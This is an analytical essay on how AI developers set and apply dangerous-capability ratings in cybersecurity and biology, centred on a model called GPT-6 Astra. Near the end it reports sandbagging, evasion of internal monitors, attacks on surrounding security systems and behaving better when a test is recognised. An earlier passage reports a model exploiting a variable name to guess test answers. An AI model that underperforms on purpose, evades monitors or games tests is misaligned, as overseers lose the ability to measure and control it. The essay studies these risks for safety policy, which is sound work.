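In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and a computer terminal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes a staff member as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusals and a system that passed suspicious requests to experts for review. OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model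 the same rating for the same reason.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. A model at that level can build working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model designed for programming, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in this area, again as a precaution.

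That same month, Anthropic had to make a similar judgement about automated AI research. This time it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule the capability out. Under its policy at the time, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

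### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In 2026, OpenAI quickly took precautions with GPT-6 Astra, before it had concluded that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. When it announced on 7 August that it could not rule that level out, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that it did, and Astra became the first model the company rated Critical.

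OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. But some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from newer flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

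OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 it had broken into the official release. Starting from an ordinary user account, it took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

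This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but the threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, and it's debatable whether these results meet that condition. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement. Erring towards Critical was sensible, since the company had already begun preparing the necessary safeguards.

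OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. OpenAI based its ratings for the model on quite different kinds of reasoning.

| Threshold | OpenAI's judgement | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Reached | Successful attacks in tests |
| Biology and chemistry, High | Treated as reached | Precaution |
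| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Not reached | Inability argument |
| AI self-improvement, High | Not reached | Inability argument |

### Astra's two biology ratings

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about whether a model can help novices with known threats. OpenAI tested for this with four sets of questions about troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge. Astra refused to answer many of them, so OpenAI also calculated what Astra would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer.

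| Test | Level of concern | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra exceeded the level of concern on three of the four tests, though on one of them, the tacit knowledge test, it did so only after the adjustment. It refused 16 of the 60 questions on that test and got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. It would therefore probably have passed 80% if it had answered the refused questions as well as it answered the others.

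Under a strict bottleneck assessment, the low score on published protocols might have been enough to clear Astra. OpenAI was right not to use it that way. The threshold for concern on that test was the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group with doctorates, and a model could score lower and still help a novice a great deal. The four tests also measure overlapping skills, so the low score does not show that Astra lacked a separate ability that every attacker needs.

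The Critical threshold covers models that can help experts create new threats, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI's tests for this threshold focus on biological design, which the company considers one of the bottlenecks. Astra scored below the level of concern on all four tests. For example, it scored 0.528 on predicting how well modified virus shells would assemble, where the level of concern was 0.600, and 0.40 on predicting how changes to a human protein would affect its function, where the level was 0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 on the virus shell test, so there was no sign of progress on that test.

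The weak point is OpenAI's choice of the levels of concern. OpenAI says they were difficult to set for three of the four tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra would have exceeded the level for virus shells if OpenAI had set it at 0.5 instead of 0.6. The tasks are also much narrower than designing a new pathogen, so the results are only indirect evidence about that ability.

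A score far below the level of concern can be falsely reassuring if the test is poor. Astra scored 0% on a protein-binding test where the level of concern was 30%, and 11% on a DNA design test where it was 90%. OpenAI is retiring both tests. On the protein test, some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that each question had exactly one right answer. The DNA test used other models' predictions as the standard, so a higher score might have meant only that Astra was reproducing their mistakes.

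### What further testing is for

Once safeguards are in place, further tests can help developers aim them at the right uses. Anthropic's experts thought models would add to the danger mainly by helping with long processes that require many exchanges. The company therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's protections on many different questions, and worried less about someone extracting a single fact. Its new classifiers, which check requests and answers, initially covered only biological weapons.

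Developers also have to test the safeguards, because their case for safety now depends on controlling the model rather than on its inability to cause harm. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, somebody making ten such requests would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, if the outcomes were independent. Classifiers and account bans provide further protection, so developers need to test the layers together as well as separately.

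Another purpose of testing is to tell whether a model has reached the next threshold. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had to establish that the model did not need the even stricter protections of Level 4. OpenAI has begun preparing for models that reach Critical in biology, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, who helped it identify bottlenecks besides design. These included coming up with ideas, getting practical help in the laboratory and automating laboratory work. Testing whether models can help with these would make the argument that a model lacks Critical capability depend less on design tasks.

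Tests could also show that a developer can relax its safeguards. Anthropic said it might remove the Level 3 protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, and OpenAI says laboratory trials may change its High rating for Astra. But only a large trial can show that a model gives little help. Suppose a developer will relax its safeguards if a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success rate, and the model in fact makes no difference. If 20% of novices succeed without the model, the trial needs about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes a doubling. If only 5% succeed without it, the trial needs about 620 in each group. The 2025 laboratory trial had fewer than 80 in each group.

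### The cost of false alarms

Safeguards can get in the way of useful work, including work to make systems safer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may have to review an action before Astra continues, while the task stops entirely in software that connects to Astra directly. OpenAI acknowledged that it expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately intends.

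Even if a classifier is accurate, most of the requests it blocks will be harmless when very few requests are dangerous. Suppose users make 10 million legitimate biology requests and 100 dangerous ones. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate requests and catches 95% of the dangerous ones will block 10,000 legitimate requests and 95 dangerous ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Preventing an epidemic may justify this, but blocking legitimate requests hinders researchers.

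Developers can make safeguards less burdensome by narrowing them and exempting vetted users. Anthropic does both, and OpenAI is gradually giving more defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. These measures seem better than waiting for proof. However, exemptions favour established organisations over independent researchers, and somebody might steal or misuse a trusted account.

### Whether precaution excuses weak testing

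A developer has less reason to pay for a trial if it will apply the same safeguards whatever the result. It can keep saying that it cannot rule out a danger, and nobody learns how large the danger is. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating in biology in July 2025, and did the same for Astra 14 months later. In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite judgement in 25 days. This was faster partly because testers can safely attack a copy of a browser, while laboratory trials in biology are slow and can use only harmless substitutes.

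*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place, and argues that its standard for them is so vague that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. Both points are fair, because precaution is better than releasing a model unprotected but only helps if the protections exist and work.

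A developer could answer much of this objection by stating, when it makes a precautionary rating, which tests it will run next, by when, and what results would change the rating. It would also need to replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the High level of concern. If it retired them without replacing them, the evidence for the rating would look weaker even though the model was just as capable.

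### No higher level to move to

Developers usually take precautions by treating a model as one level more dangerous than testers have shown. They cannot do this at the top of the scale. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, so a later model could be far better at hacking and get the same rating. The rating also does not determine whether the company will release a model. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the Critical rating, because it considered the safeguards sufficient.

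Above that level, the decision depends on whether safeguards are improving as fast as capabilities, which may be harder to tell with stronger models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Undetected underperformance weakens an inability argument (that the model can't cause the harm), and evading monitors weakens a control argument (that safeguards would prevent it), so a developer may not be able to rely on one when the other fails.

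Developers might then have to rely more on an argument that the model is aligned. In tests based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. This is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. A model may also behave better when it recognises that its alignment is being tested.

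If none of these arguments is strong enough, the remaining options are to restrict the model to very few users, delay its release or stop developing it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened protections, so delays are possible in practice. But SaferAI's review found that most companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Developers' commitments would be more credible if they specified in advance what evidence of weak safeguards would stop a release, and who could enforce that decision.
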